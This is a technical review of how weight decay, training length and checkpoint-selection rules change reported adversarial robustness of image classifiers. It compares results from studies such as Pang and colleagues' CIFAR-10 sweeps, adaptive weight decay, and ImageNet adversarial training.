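# How weight decay, training length and stopping rules affect measurements of adversarial robustness

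## Robust accuracy and the training settings behind it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small changes to its inputs to cause mistakes. For image classifiers, researchers usually report it as the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. That percentage depends on routine details of training as well as on the method a paper proposes. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the same network several times and changed only the weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Accuracy under attack rose from 49.45% to 56.60%, while accuracy on unmodified images stayed near 86%. They warned that a gap of that size could easily exceed the gain from a newly proposed defence.

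### What robust accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The alteration should leave the true answer alone: a picture of a ship still shows a ship. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and leaderboard for robust models, give a formal definition. A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ with correct label $y$, produces one score (a logit) for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An attack succeeds if it finds a perturbation $\delta$ in a set $\Delta$ of allowed perturbations such that

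$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y.$$

The set $\Delta$ defines the threat model. Most papers use a ball of fixed radius, $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This is the standard radius for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, RobustBench uses 4/255. The attacker also knows the whole model, including its weights.

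Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Some papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

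The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, give in their survey of the field, each step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(x_t, y; \theta))\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the attack leaves fixed. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then moves the image back into the allowed set if the step took it outside. The attack usually starts from a random point in that set.

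PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Pang and colleagues used steps of 2/255 and restarted the attack from five random points. Ten steps cover 20/255 in total, more than the 16/255 width of the allowed range, so the attack can reach any point in the set, though it may still miss the ones that fool the model.

AutoAttack is a stronger standard test that runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and the other a loss based on the gaps between logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. The network that scored 56.60% under PGD-10 in Pang and colleagues' experiments scored 52.19% under AutoAttack. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the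 4.4-point difference comes entirely from the attack.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on unmodified inputs. Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked inputs instead. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, set out its objective. For $n$ training examples, and in the notation of the PGD formula above, it is

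$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_k \in \Delta}\; \ell(x_k + \delta_k,\, y_k;\, \theta).$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current model to make perturbed copies, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on those copies. With a ten-step attack, each update needs about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in standard training. This extra computation is one reason papers seldom repeat their experiments across many settings.

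TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a widely used variant. Its loss has one term for accuracy on clean inputs and another that penalises changes in the model's output when the input is perturbed, and a weight sets the balance between them.

### Weight decay and the meaning of λ

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on one batch and moves the weights a short distance against it. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the distance. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, start from the original form of weight decay, which adds a shrinking factor to that step:

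$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla f_t(\theta_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the loss on batch $t$. Each update removes a fraction $\lambda$ of every weight, and a weight that received no gradient would decay exponentially towards zero.

An L2 penalty looks different on paper. It leaves the update rule alone and adds $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. The gradient of that term is $\lambda'\theta$, so the SGD step becomes

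$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla f_t(\theta_t) + \lambda'\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda')\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla f_t(\theta_t).$$

For plain SGD, an L2 penalty with coefficient $\lambda'$ is equivalent to weight decay with $\lambda = \eta\lambda'$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Software libraries therefore commonly use one name for both. PyTorch's *SGD* documentation, for example, describes its weight decay parameter as an L2 penalty. The code multiplies the weights by this parameter, adds the result to the gradient, and then multiplies by the learning rate. When a robustness paper reports SGD with a weight decay of 0.0005, that value is normally the penalty coefficient $\lambda'$, so the fraction of each weight removed per step also depends on the learning rate.

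The equivalence breaks down for Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the L2 penalty sits in the loss, its gradient goes through the same division, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty coefficient turns this into uniform decay. Their remedy, AdamW, takes the decay out of the division. In the version that PyTorch's *AdamW* implements, the update is

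$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+c} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t,$$

with $c$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one paper trains with SGD at $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a learning rate of 0.1, and another with AdamW at $\lambda = 0.05$ and a learning rate of 0.001. The second $\lambda$ is a hundred times larger, but the product $\eta\lambda$, the fraction of the weights that each step removes before momentum is included, is 0.00005 in both. SGD in robustness papers nearly always uses momentum that carries 90% of the previous step's direction into the next one, so each contribution to the gradient, including the penalty, eventually acts about ten times over. The SGD weights therefore shrink by a fraction of roughly 0.0005 per step, ten times as fast as the AdamW weights, despite the smaller $\lambda$. Even matching the shrinkage would not make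 the two settings equivalent, because the gradient steps that the decay works against also differ in size. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) goes further and argues that momentum alone is enough to make an L2 penalty differ from true weight decay.

Weight decay conventions also differ between fields and libraries, and can differ within a single paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical AdamW value for large language models, two hundred times the usual SGD value in robustness work. In MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay*, a variant of AdamW drops the learning rate from the decay term, and a note recommends much smaller values than in PyTorch. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) trains its robust networks with SGD at $\lambda = 0.0005$ and a set of smaller models with AdamW at 0.0001. At the starting learning rates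 of 0.1 and 0.001, and before counting momentum, the SGD setting shrinks the weights 500 times as much per step, although the two coefficients differ only by a factor of five.

### Epochs, schedules and stopping rules

An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 takes 391 weight updates, and a run of 110 epochs takes about 43,000.

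The learning rate usually changes during training. In the common stepwise schedule, it starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 at two chosen epochs; other schedules lower it smoothly. Under SGD with an L2 penalty, each drop in the learning rate also cuts the shrinkage per step by the same factor, so a constant weight decay coefficient shrinks the weights mostly early in training.

Researchers then need a rule for which version of the model to test. The simplest is to train for a fixed number of epochs and test the final checkpoint, the weights at the end of the run. That number can still be chosen carefully. For example, the published TRADES code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, which Pang and colleagues count as early stopping.

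Another rule is to save the model throughout training, measure each saved version on held-out data, and test the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues argued for this after documenting robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test data while it keeps rising on training data. The held-out data should be separate from the test set. Many comparisons, including some of Rice and colleagues' own, instead use the checkpoint with the best test-set score, which slightly inflates the result.

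With a training-loss threshold, the researcher instead stops or measures each run when it first reaches a training loss fixed in advance. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues used this rule in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) to compare optimisation algorithms fairly. They stopped training linear models at a loss of 0.001, or after 200,000 iterations if the loss was still higher. For convolutional networks, they recorded accuracy at the first epoch below the threshold, and they raised the threshold to 0.1 for large perturbations because it was hard to reduce the loss further.

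The choice of when to stop training interacts with weight decay, because weight decay changes how fast the loss falls. Pang and colleagues saw networks with smaller $\lambda$ learn faster at first and begin to overfit sooner. If two runs differ only in $\lambda$, the one with weaker decay might reach a loss of 0.1 at epoch 60 and the other at epoch 100. Stopping each run at that loss would compare a 60-epoch model with a 100-epoch model, and the learning rate may drop between those epochs. Stopping both at epoch 80 would equalise training length but not loss. Picking the best checkpoint from each run would equalise neither. The three comparisons can therefore give different estimates of the effect of weight decay.

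The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on the other settings. In experiments with standard training, Loshchilov and Hutter found that good combinations of learning rate and L2 coefficient lay along a diagonal, so changing only one of them from a good setting made results worse, while changing both together could improve them. They also found that the best weight decay gets smaller as the number of updates grows, so a value tuned for 110 epochs may well be too strong for 300.

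### How much published settings vary

Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 from the papers and code. Five of these methods show how much the settings vary. Madry and colleagues (2018) set out the original PGD recipe. Cai and colleagues (2018) gradually strengthen the attack during training, and Wang and colleagues (2019) adapt the attack steps as training proceeds. The other two are TRADES and the early-stopped PGD training of Rice and colleagues.

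| Method | Starting learning rate | Epochs | Learning rate drops at epoch | λ | Stops training early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 0.1 | 200 | 100, 150 | 0.0002 | No |
| Cai and colleagues | 0.1 | 300 | 150, 250 | 0.0005 | No |
| TRADES | 0.1 | 76 | 75 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.01 | 120 | 60, 100 | 0.0001 | No |
| Rice and colleagues | 0.1 | 200 | 100, 150 | 0.0005 | Yes |

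Of the 21 methods, four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only the two in the table stopped training early. Between Wang and colleagues and Rice and colleagues, the weight decay $\lambda$ differs by a factor of five and the starting learning rate $\eta$ by a factor of ten, so the product $\eta\lambda$ differs by a factor of fifty. A comparison of robust accuracy between two such papers therefore also reflects these differences in training settings.

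Some recent papers use the same weight decay with SGD, 0.0005, but still train for different lengths. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) trains for 110 epochs in one set of experiments, to save time, and for 200 in another, to match competing methods. *Beyond Activation Alignment* also trains for 110 epochs, but lowers the learning rate at epochs 55, 75 and 90, whereas Pang and colleagues' 110-epoch recipe first lowers it at epoch 100.

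### What a rerun can test

A controlled rerun repeats an experiment but changes one or more training settings and keeps the rest fixed. How to interpret the result depends on the original paper's claim.

An absolute figure for robust error depends on the training settings that produced it. Rice and colleagues reported 43.2% robust error for early-stopped PGD training on CIFAR-10, against a PGD attack with radius 8/255. Someone can check that figure by repeating the run with the same settings. A run with a different weight decay will probably give a different figure, but this would not show that the original was wrong.

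Other claims rank methods. When Croce and colleagues described the RobustBench leaderboard, its top three CIFAR-10 entries had robust accuracies of 66.56%, 65.87% and 64.58%. The gap between first and third was about two points, far less than the change Pang and colleagues produced in their network by varying weight decay alone. Rankings are fragile when each method comes with its own settings. For example, researchers generally considered TRADES, with a reported robust error of 43.4%, a substantial advance over PGD training. When Rice and colleagues stopped PGD training early too, it matched TRADES, with a robust error of 43.2%.

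Tsilivis and colleagues argued that the choice of optimisation algorithm matters more for robustness as the perturbation gets larger. They trained small fully connected networks to tell apart two handwritten digits, using either gradient descent or sign descent, which keeps only the sign of each gradient. Without perturbations, the two algorithms did about equally well. With perturbations of radius 0.2, sign descent was ahead by 4.11 points on average over three random seeds. In convolutional networks, gradient descent was ahead instead, but the gap still widened as the perturbations grew.

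They explain the gap by arguing that each algorithm steers training towards solutions with small weights, but under a different measure of size. Weight decay also keeps weights small, but does so directly. Rerunning the comparison with weight decay would therefore test this explanation as well as the size of the gap, provided that the stopping rule made both algorithms fit the training data equally closely.

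## How weight decay changes measured robustness

The size of weight decay's effect on robust accuracy depends on the training method, the dataset and the length of the run, and too much decay is harmful. The sweep by Pang and colleagues is the natural starting point because it varied only λ.

### The sweep on CIFAR-10

Their main network, WRN-34-10, is a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the basic number of channels in each. They ran PGD adversarial training for 110 epochs with perturbations of up to 8/255, using SGD with momentum and batches of 128. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105. They tested the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run. They repeated the comparison on WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide. The table gives their results, in percent, for the three values of λ in common use.

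| Network | λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

On WRN-34-10, raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added 7.15 points of PGD-10 accuracy and 5.76 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points, so tuning λ on clean accuracy would have given no reason to prefer one value over another. Doubling the network's width had a much smaller effect than changing λ, adding about one point under either attack at λ = 0.0005.

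The gain is smaller under the stronger AutoAttack than under PGD-10, by about a fifth on WRN-34-10 and about a quarter on WRN-34-20. Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy may contribute to this difference. Most of the gain remains, though, so stronger weight decay did more than make PGD less effective.

The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds. The trend is still unlikely to be due to chance, because robust accuracy rises with λ at every step, on both networks and under both attacks. TRADES also improved when Pang and colleagues raised its λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005.

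Few of the other settings tested mattered as much. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less confident answers, added about one point of PGD-10 accuracy at best. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed accuracy by less than half a point. Batch size was an exception, since increasing it from 128 to 512 while leaving the learning rate at 0.1 lowered PGD-10 accuracy on WRN-34-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 as well brought accuracy back up to 55.49%.

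Weight decay may be part of the reason. Making batches four times as large cuts the number of updates to a quarter, which at a fixed learning rate and λ also cuts the total shrinkage of the weights to a quarter. Quadrupling the learning rate restores the total shrinkage but also makes each gradient step larger, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Why stronger decay might help

Networks with a small λ overfit sooner, but that doesn't explain the gap by itself. Pang and colleagues compared best checkpoints, so the table doesn't reflect any robust accuracy a network lost after its peak.

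Early overfitting could still lower the peak. In this kind of schedule, robust accuracy typically jumps when the learning rate first drops. A network that has already started to overfit by epoch 100 may gain less from that drop than one that hasn't. Pang and colleagues tested this by lowering the learning rate earlier, before the networks with small λ began to overfit. The network with λ = 0.0005 was still more robust, so the timing of the drop doesn't fully explain the difference.

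Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) tested a much wider range of λ in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*. They trained WRN-28-10, a slightly shallower network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a seven-step PGD attack, and held back 10% of the training images for validation. With a small λ, robust accuracy on the validation images rose and then fell, the usual pattern of robust overfitting. A large λ prevented the fall, but the network then could not fit even its training images under attack and ended up with lower robust accuracy. The best value was 0.00089, almost twice the largest of the three common settings. Even at that value, the loss on attacked validation images rose again late in training.

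Their explanation is that the two parts of the training objective conflict. One rewards fitting the attacked images, which tends to make the weights grow, and the other penalises large weights. The network memorises if λ is too small, because the first part dominates, and underfits if λ is too large, because the penalty dominates. This accounts for a curve with a peak in the middle, but it doesn't explain why memorising should reduce robust accuracy so much and clean accuracy so little.

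Pang and colleagues also plotted the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the predicted class changes. For a given image, they took a plane with the perturbation found by PGD-10 as one axis and a random direction as the other, and marked where the network still classified the image correctly. The correct region extended further from the image with λ = 0.0005 than with λ = 0.0001. They concluded that a suitable weight decay enlarges the margin between images and the boundary.

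That is plausible, but the pictures nearly restate the result. If a network has higher PGD-10 accuracy, its decision boundary must lie beyond the allowed perturbation on more images, at least in the direction PGD-10 found. The pictures also cover only single planes through selected images, and they cannot show why smaller weights would move the boundary.

One tempting answer is that smaller weights make the output change more slowly as the input changes. For many layers in these networks that reasoning fails. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread. If a layer feeds directly into batch normalisation, multiplying its weights by a positive constant $c$ leaves the network's output the same, apart from a tiny numerical constant. Its loss therefore satisfies

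$$L(c\,\theta) = L(\theta), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \nabla L(c\,\theta) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

Halving the weights in these layers doesn't change the predictions, but it doubles the gradient. Because the weights are also half as long, an SGD step changes their direction about four times as much. The change in direction per step is proportional to $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. By keeping $\|\theta\|$ small, weight decay therefore acts like a higher learning rate for these layers. Some of the benefit that papers attribute to "smaller weights" may come from this change in how the network trains. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could vary λ while adjusting the learning rate to keep $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$ the same.

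### Where the effect is small

Adversarial training with a full PGD attack is slow, so researchers have developed faster versions. FastAT uses a one-step attack. FreeAT processes each batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the weights. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with each method at λ = 0.0002 and λ = 0.0005. The table compares each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, with that of ordinary PGD training.

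| Training method | Change in clean accuracy | Change in PGD-10 accuracy | Change in AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, 110 epochs | −0.07 | +4.52 | +3.47 |
| FastAT, 15 epochs | +0.74 | +1.01 | +1.07 |
| FreeAT, 24 epochs | +0.75 | +1.24 | +1.42 |

Pang and colleagues took these results as a sign that their findings apply to other methods. Both methods do show a gain in AutoAttack accuracy, but it is less than half as large as the original gain and about the same size as the rise in clean accuracy.

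Training length is one possible reason. FastAT's learning rate rises to 0.2 and falls back to zero, so it averages about 0.1 over 15 epochs. The ordinary PGD run stays at 0.1 for 100 epochs. Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights roughly a seventh as much in total in the FastAT run, and the network has less time to overfit. The runs also differ in training attack and schedule, so the cause can't be identified from this comparison alone.

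Even on CIFAR-10, λ = 0.0005 is not always a good choice. Pang and colleagues tried several activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied between layers, on a smaller network, ResNet-18. For four of them (ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh), they had to cut λ to 0.00005 because 0.0005 made the networks much worse. Comparing activation functions at a single λ would therefore have partly measured how well that λ suited each function.

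The curve looks different again on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested ViT-S, a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. They replaced the first layer of each with a short stack of convolutions. Starting from networks already trained on unmodified images, they ran 50 epochs of adversarial training with heavy data augmentation (strong random changes to the training images). Their default λ was 0.05, which comes from the recipe for training ConvNeXt on unmodified images and is on the scale common for AdamW. They also tried 0.005 and 0.5. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for perturbations of up to 4/255.

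| Architecture | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 (default) | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0 | 44.0 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.2 | 47.5 | 27.5 |

The paper's main text describes weight decay as having no impact around the default. This is accurate below the default, where a tenfold reduction lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Above it, a tenfold increase lowered robust accuracy by 6.8 points for ViT-S and 20 for ConvNeXt-T. The table doesn't give clean accuracy at λ = 0.5, so it is unclear whether these networks lost robustness in particular or failed to fit the data.

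Robustness changes little when weight decay is lowered below the default, which fits the idea that weight decay helps mainly by limiting robust overfitting. Overfitting may be limited in this setup anyway, because heavy augmentation makes memorising harder, ImageNet has far more training images than CIFAR-10, and 50 epochs is a fairly short run. If so, weakening the decay should reduce robustness only slightly. Singh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they tried only three values, a factor of ten apart, so their results can't show where between 0.05 and 0.5 robustness starts to fall.

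### Adaptive weight decay

Ghiasi and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed λ with one that changes at every step. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on batch $t$. In each SGD step, the data pull the weights with strength $\eta\|g_t\|$ and the L2 penalty pulls them with strength $\eta\lambda\|\theta_t\|$, so the ratio of the penalty's pull to the data's is $\lambda\|\theta_t\| / \|g_t\|$. With a fixed λ this ratio drifts during training as the gradients and weights change. Adaptive weight decay holds it at a chosen constant $r$, which means setting

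$$\lambda_t = r\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|\theta_t\|}.$$

The method then smooths $\lambda_t$ slightly by averaging it with earlier values, and uses the result in the ordinary update. This adds almost no computation, since training already computes the gradient. With $r = 0.022$, a typical choice in the paper's experiments, the penalty's gradient is always about 2.2% as large as the gradient of the data loss. The decay is therefore strong when the loss gradients are large and fades as they approach zero, whereas a fixed $\lambda$ would keep shrinking the weights.

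They tuned the fixed λ carefully to make the comparison fair. For CIFAR-10 they tried 17 values of λ from 0.00005 to 0.005, each a third larger than the last, but only nine values of $r$. They chose checkpoints using the held-out images and tested those checkpoints with AutoAttack at 8/255. These are their results, with robust accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive | Gain |
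|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19 | 50.03 | 4.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53 | 27.15 | 4.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73 | 19.74 | 3.01 |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16 | 47.10 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73 | 79.24 | 0.51 |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35 | 39.22 | 6.87 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Clean accuracy also rose on every dataset except Flowers, where it fell by 0.6 points.

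The best fixed values of λ in the table span a factor of 10,000, from SVHN to Flowers. Some of that spread may come from the architecture, because the last three datasets used ResNet-18 and the first three used WRN-28-10. Whatever the cause, a λ taken from a CIFAR-10 paper could be badly wrong in another setup. The best fixed λ for Flowers, 0.005, is the top of the range that the paper describes, so a larger value might have done better and reduced the gain.

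Training length also changes the comparison. Ghiasi and colleagues retuned the fixed λ for four run lengths on CIFAR-10 and kept $r$ at about 0.022 in each.

| Epochs | Best fixed λ | AutoAttack accuracy, fixed | AutoAttack accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00158 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0.00211 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| 200 | 0.00158 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| 300 | 0.00089 | 44.5 | 48.8 |

The adaptive method leads by 1.5 points at 50 epochs and by 4.3 at 200, mostly because the fixed-λ network has got worse by then. When each method is trained for its own best length, fixed λ reaches 48.0% after 50 epochs and adaptive decay reaches 51.2% after 100, a gain of 3.2 points. Some of the headline gain therefore comes from comparing the methods at a length that doesn't suit the baseline.

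The same paper reports the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255 and 200 epochs three times. The best fixed λ is 0.00089 once and 0.00158 twice, with AutoAttack accuracies of 45.2%, 44.7% and 45.7%. Differences of one percentage point in accuracy, or of a factor of two in the best λ, may therefore mean very little.

The choice of decay method generally mattered more at larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, adaptive decay added 0.5 points at a radius of 2/255, 2.3 at 4/255, 3.7 at 6/255, 4.9 at 8/255 and 3.7 at 16/255. Ghiasi and colleagues also ran a form of adversarial training that takes less compute on ImageNet at 4/255. They saw no overfitting with a fixed λ, and adaptive decay did about as well as fixed decay. This agrees with the flat part of the ImageNet results from Singh and colleagues and is further evidence that the benefit depends on having overfitting to prevent.

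The reason the adaptive method works is less certain. On CIFAR-10, its networks ended with much smaller weights, with an overall norm of 7.11 compared with 35.58 for the best fixed λ. They also reached a lower value of the fixed-λ training objective, 0.08 against 0.58, although the adaptive method never minimised that objective directly. Ghiasi and colleagues took this as a sign that adaptive decay makes optimisation easier. But on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, adaptive decay improved robust accuracy even though the objective was higher. Part of the lower objective on CIFAR-10 could also come from rescaling alone, because smaller weights in layers that feed directly into batch normalisation reduce the penalty without changing what the network computes.

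### Standard training and attackers without the weights

All the results so far are for adversarially trained networks and an attacker who knows the network's weights. Standard training gives almost no protection against such an attacker at 8/255. But weight decay can matter even without adversarial training when the attacker has less information.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two such attackers. One mounts a transfer attack, in which it builds adversarial examples on its own networks, called surrogates, and tries to fool the target with them. The experiments used ten surrogates. The other mounts a query attack, in which it sends altered images to the target and uses the returned scores to improve the next attempt. For this, the experiments used Square Attack with a limit of 500 queries per image.

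They trained ResNet-18 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images with 18 values of λ between 0.000001 and 0.01, left the other settings at their defaults, and averaged three runs for each value. They also trained small ensembles, with each member trained on a separate part of the data, and averaged the members' scores. The table shows selected results, in percent, for a single network and for an ensemble of three trained on equal parts of the data. "Transfer" and "query" mean robust accuracy against each attack.

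| λ | Single: clean | Single: transfer | Single: query | Ensemble: clean | Ensemble: transfer | Ensemble: query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88 | 16 | 27 | 82 | 64 | 35 |
| 0.000004 | 87 | 41 | 26 | 83 | 62 | 30 |
| 0.00008 | 94 | 1 | 34 | 84 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.0005 | 95 | 0 | 28 | 92 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.002 | 93 | 0 | 33 | 92 | 1 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 79 | 11 | 16 | 86 | 7 | 32 |

For a single network, robustness to the transfer attack peaks at λ = 0.000004, and robustness to the query attack peaks at λ = 0.00008, where almost every transfer attack succeeds. Neither peak is well established, however. Transfer robustness was 41% at its peak but 27% and 18% at the values of λ on either side, and query robustness moved up and down by several points across most of the range. The contrast between the two attacks is clearer for the ensemble, where going from the smallest λ to the default of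 0.0005 cut transfer robustness from 64% to 6% and raised query robustness from 35% to 46%.

Zimmer and Karame explain the contrast through smoothness, meaning how slowly the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\sigma$ the largest curvature of the loss there, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the prediction. A bound from earlier work, which they use, puts the size of the smallest successful perturbation $\delta$ at no less than

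$$\frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

For a given gradient, lower curvature raises this minimum, so a smoother network should be harder to fool by searching around an image. A transfer attack, by contrast, succeeds when the target responds to the same perturbations as the surrogates. Surrogates trained in the usual way are fairly smooth, and a less smooth target has gradients that point in different directions from theirs, so fewer attacks transfer to it.

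The evidence for this account is stronger for the learning rate than for weight decay. The study measured curvature and gradient similarity while changing the learning rate, but relied on earlier theory to connect weight decay to smoothness. The surrogates also used default settings, including λ = 0.0005, so a target with a tiny λ may resist the attack partly because it differs from those surrogates. An attacker who knew about the change could train surrogates with a tiny λ too.

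Early stopping is another complication. With the settings Zimmer and Karame recommend, which change all four of the training settings they studied, training lasted an average of 41 epochs instead of 186. If a small λ alone also shortened training, the sweep would mix the effect of λ with that of training length. Clean accuracy is noticeably lower at the smallest values of λ, which is consistent with this possibility.

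A second study of standard training suggests that strong decay could have a drawback. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, started from the fact that a network can represent more concepts than its internal representation has dimensions. It does this by using overlapping directions for the concepts, which is known as superposition. Pushing the representation towards one concept then also changes the others. This effect is called interference, and an attacker can exploit it by making many small changes that add up in the direction of a wrong class.

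In one experiment they trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with values of λ from 0.1 to 2.0. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001, so these values are not on the same scale as those for SGD. To estimate how many of the representation's 384 dimensions the network uses, they counted the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, needed to explain 95% of the variation. This effective dimension fell from 29 at λ = 0.1 to 6 at λ = 2.0.

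They then asked whether the overlap between classes predicts the form of successful attacks. For an attack that turns a truck into a car, for example, they used only the last layer's weights to calculate how a push from "truck" to "car" should affect the score of each of the other eight classes. They compared these predictions with the perturbation's effect on each score, estimated from gradients at the image. The average correlation rose from 0.14 at λ = 0.1 to 0.40 at λ = 0.6 and 0.79 at λ = 2.0.

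This correlation measures the structure of attacks, not robust accuracy. It includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't reflect how many failed. The paper doesn't report robust accuracy for each λ, but another of its experiments shows that the correlation can change greatly while robust accuracy barely changes. In that experiment, Stevinson and colleagues limited the representation directly by forcing it through a narrow layer. Widening that layer from two dimensions to ten lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.16. Robust accuracy against perturbations of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, even though clean accuracy rose from about 58% to 89%.

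They suggest that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. The link is strong in their simplest artificial task, where robust accuracy with a two-dimensional representation fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight. The weight decay experiment on image classifiers supports the narrower conclusion that stronger decay makes attacks follow the overlap between classes more closely. It doesn't contradict the gains that Pang and colleagues found using adversarial training and a different measure.

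### Choosing which values to test

Weight decay acts by multiplication, so a sweep should space its values by a constant factor. If the default is 0.0005, seven values, each about 2.15 times the one before, cover the range from a tenth of the default to ten times it: 0.00005, 0.00011, 0.00023, 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0023 and 0.005. Equal steps of 0.0008 over the same range would leave only one value below the default.

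A sweep of weight decay in factors of ten is too coarse on its own. The 7-point change in the sweep by Pang and colleagues occurred over a fivefold range of weight decay. They point out that Rice and colleagues varied weight decay only in factors of ten from 0.0005 upwards, which left out the smaller values that many papers used. A coarse sweep is still useful for finding the right region before a finer one, because it takes little compute.

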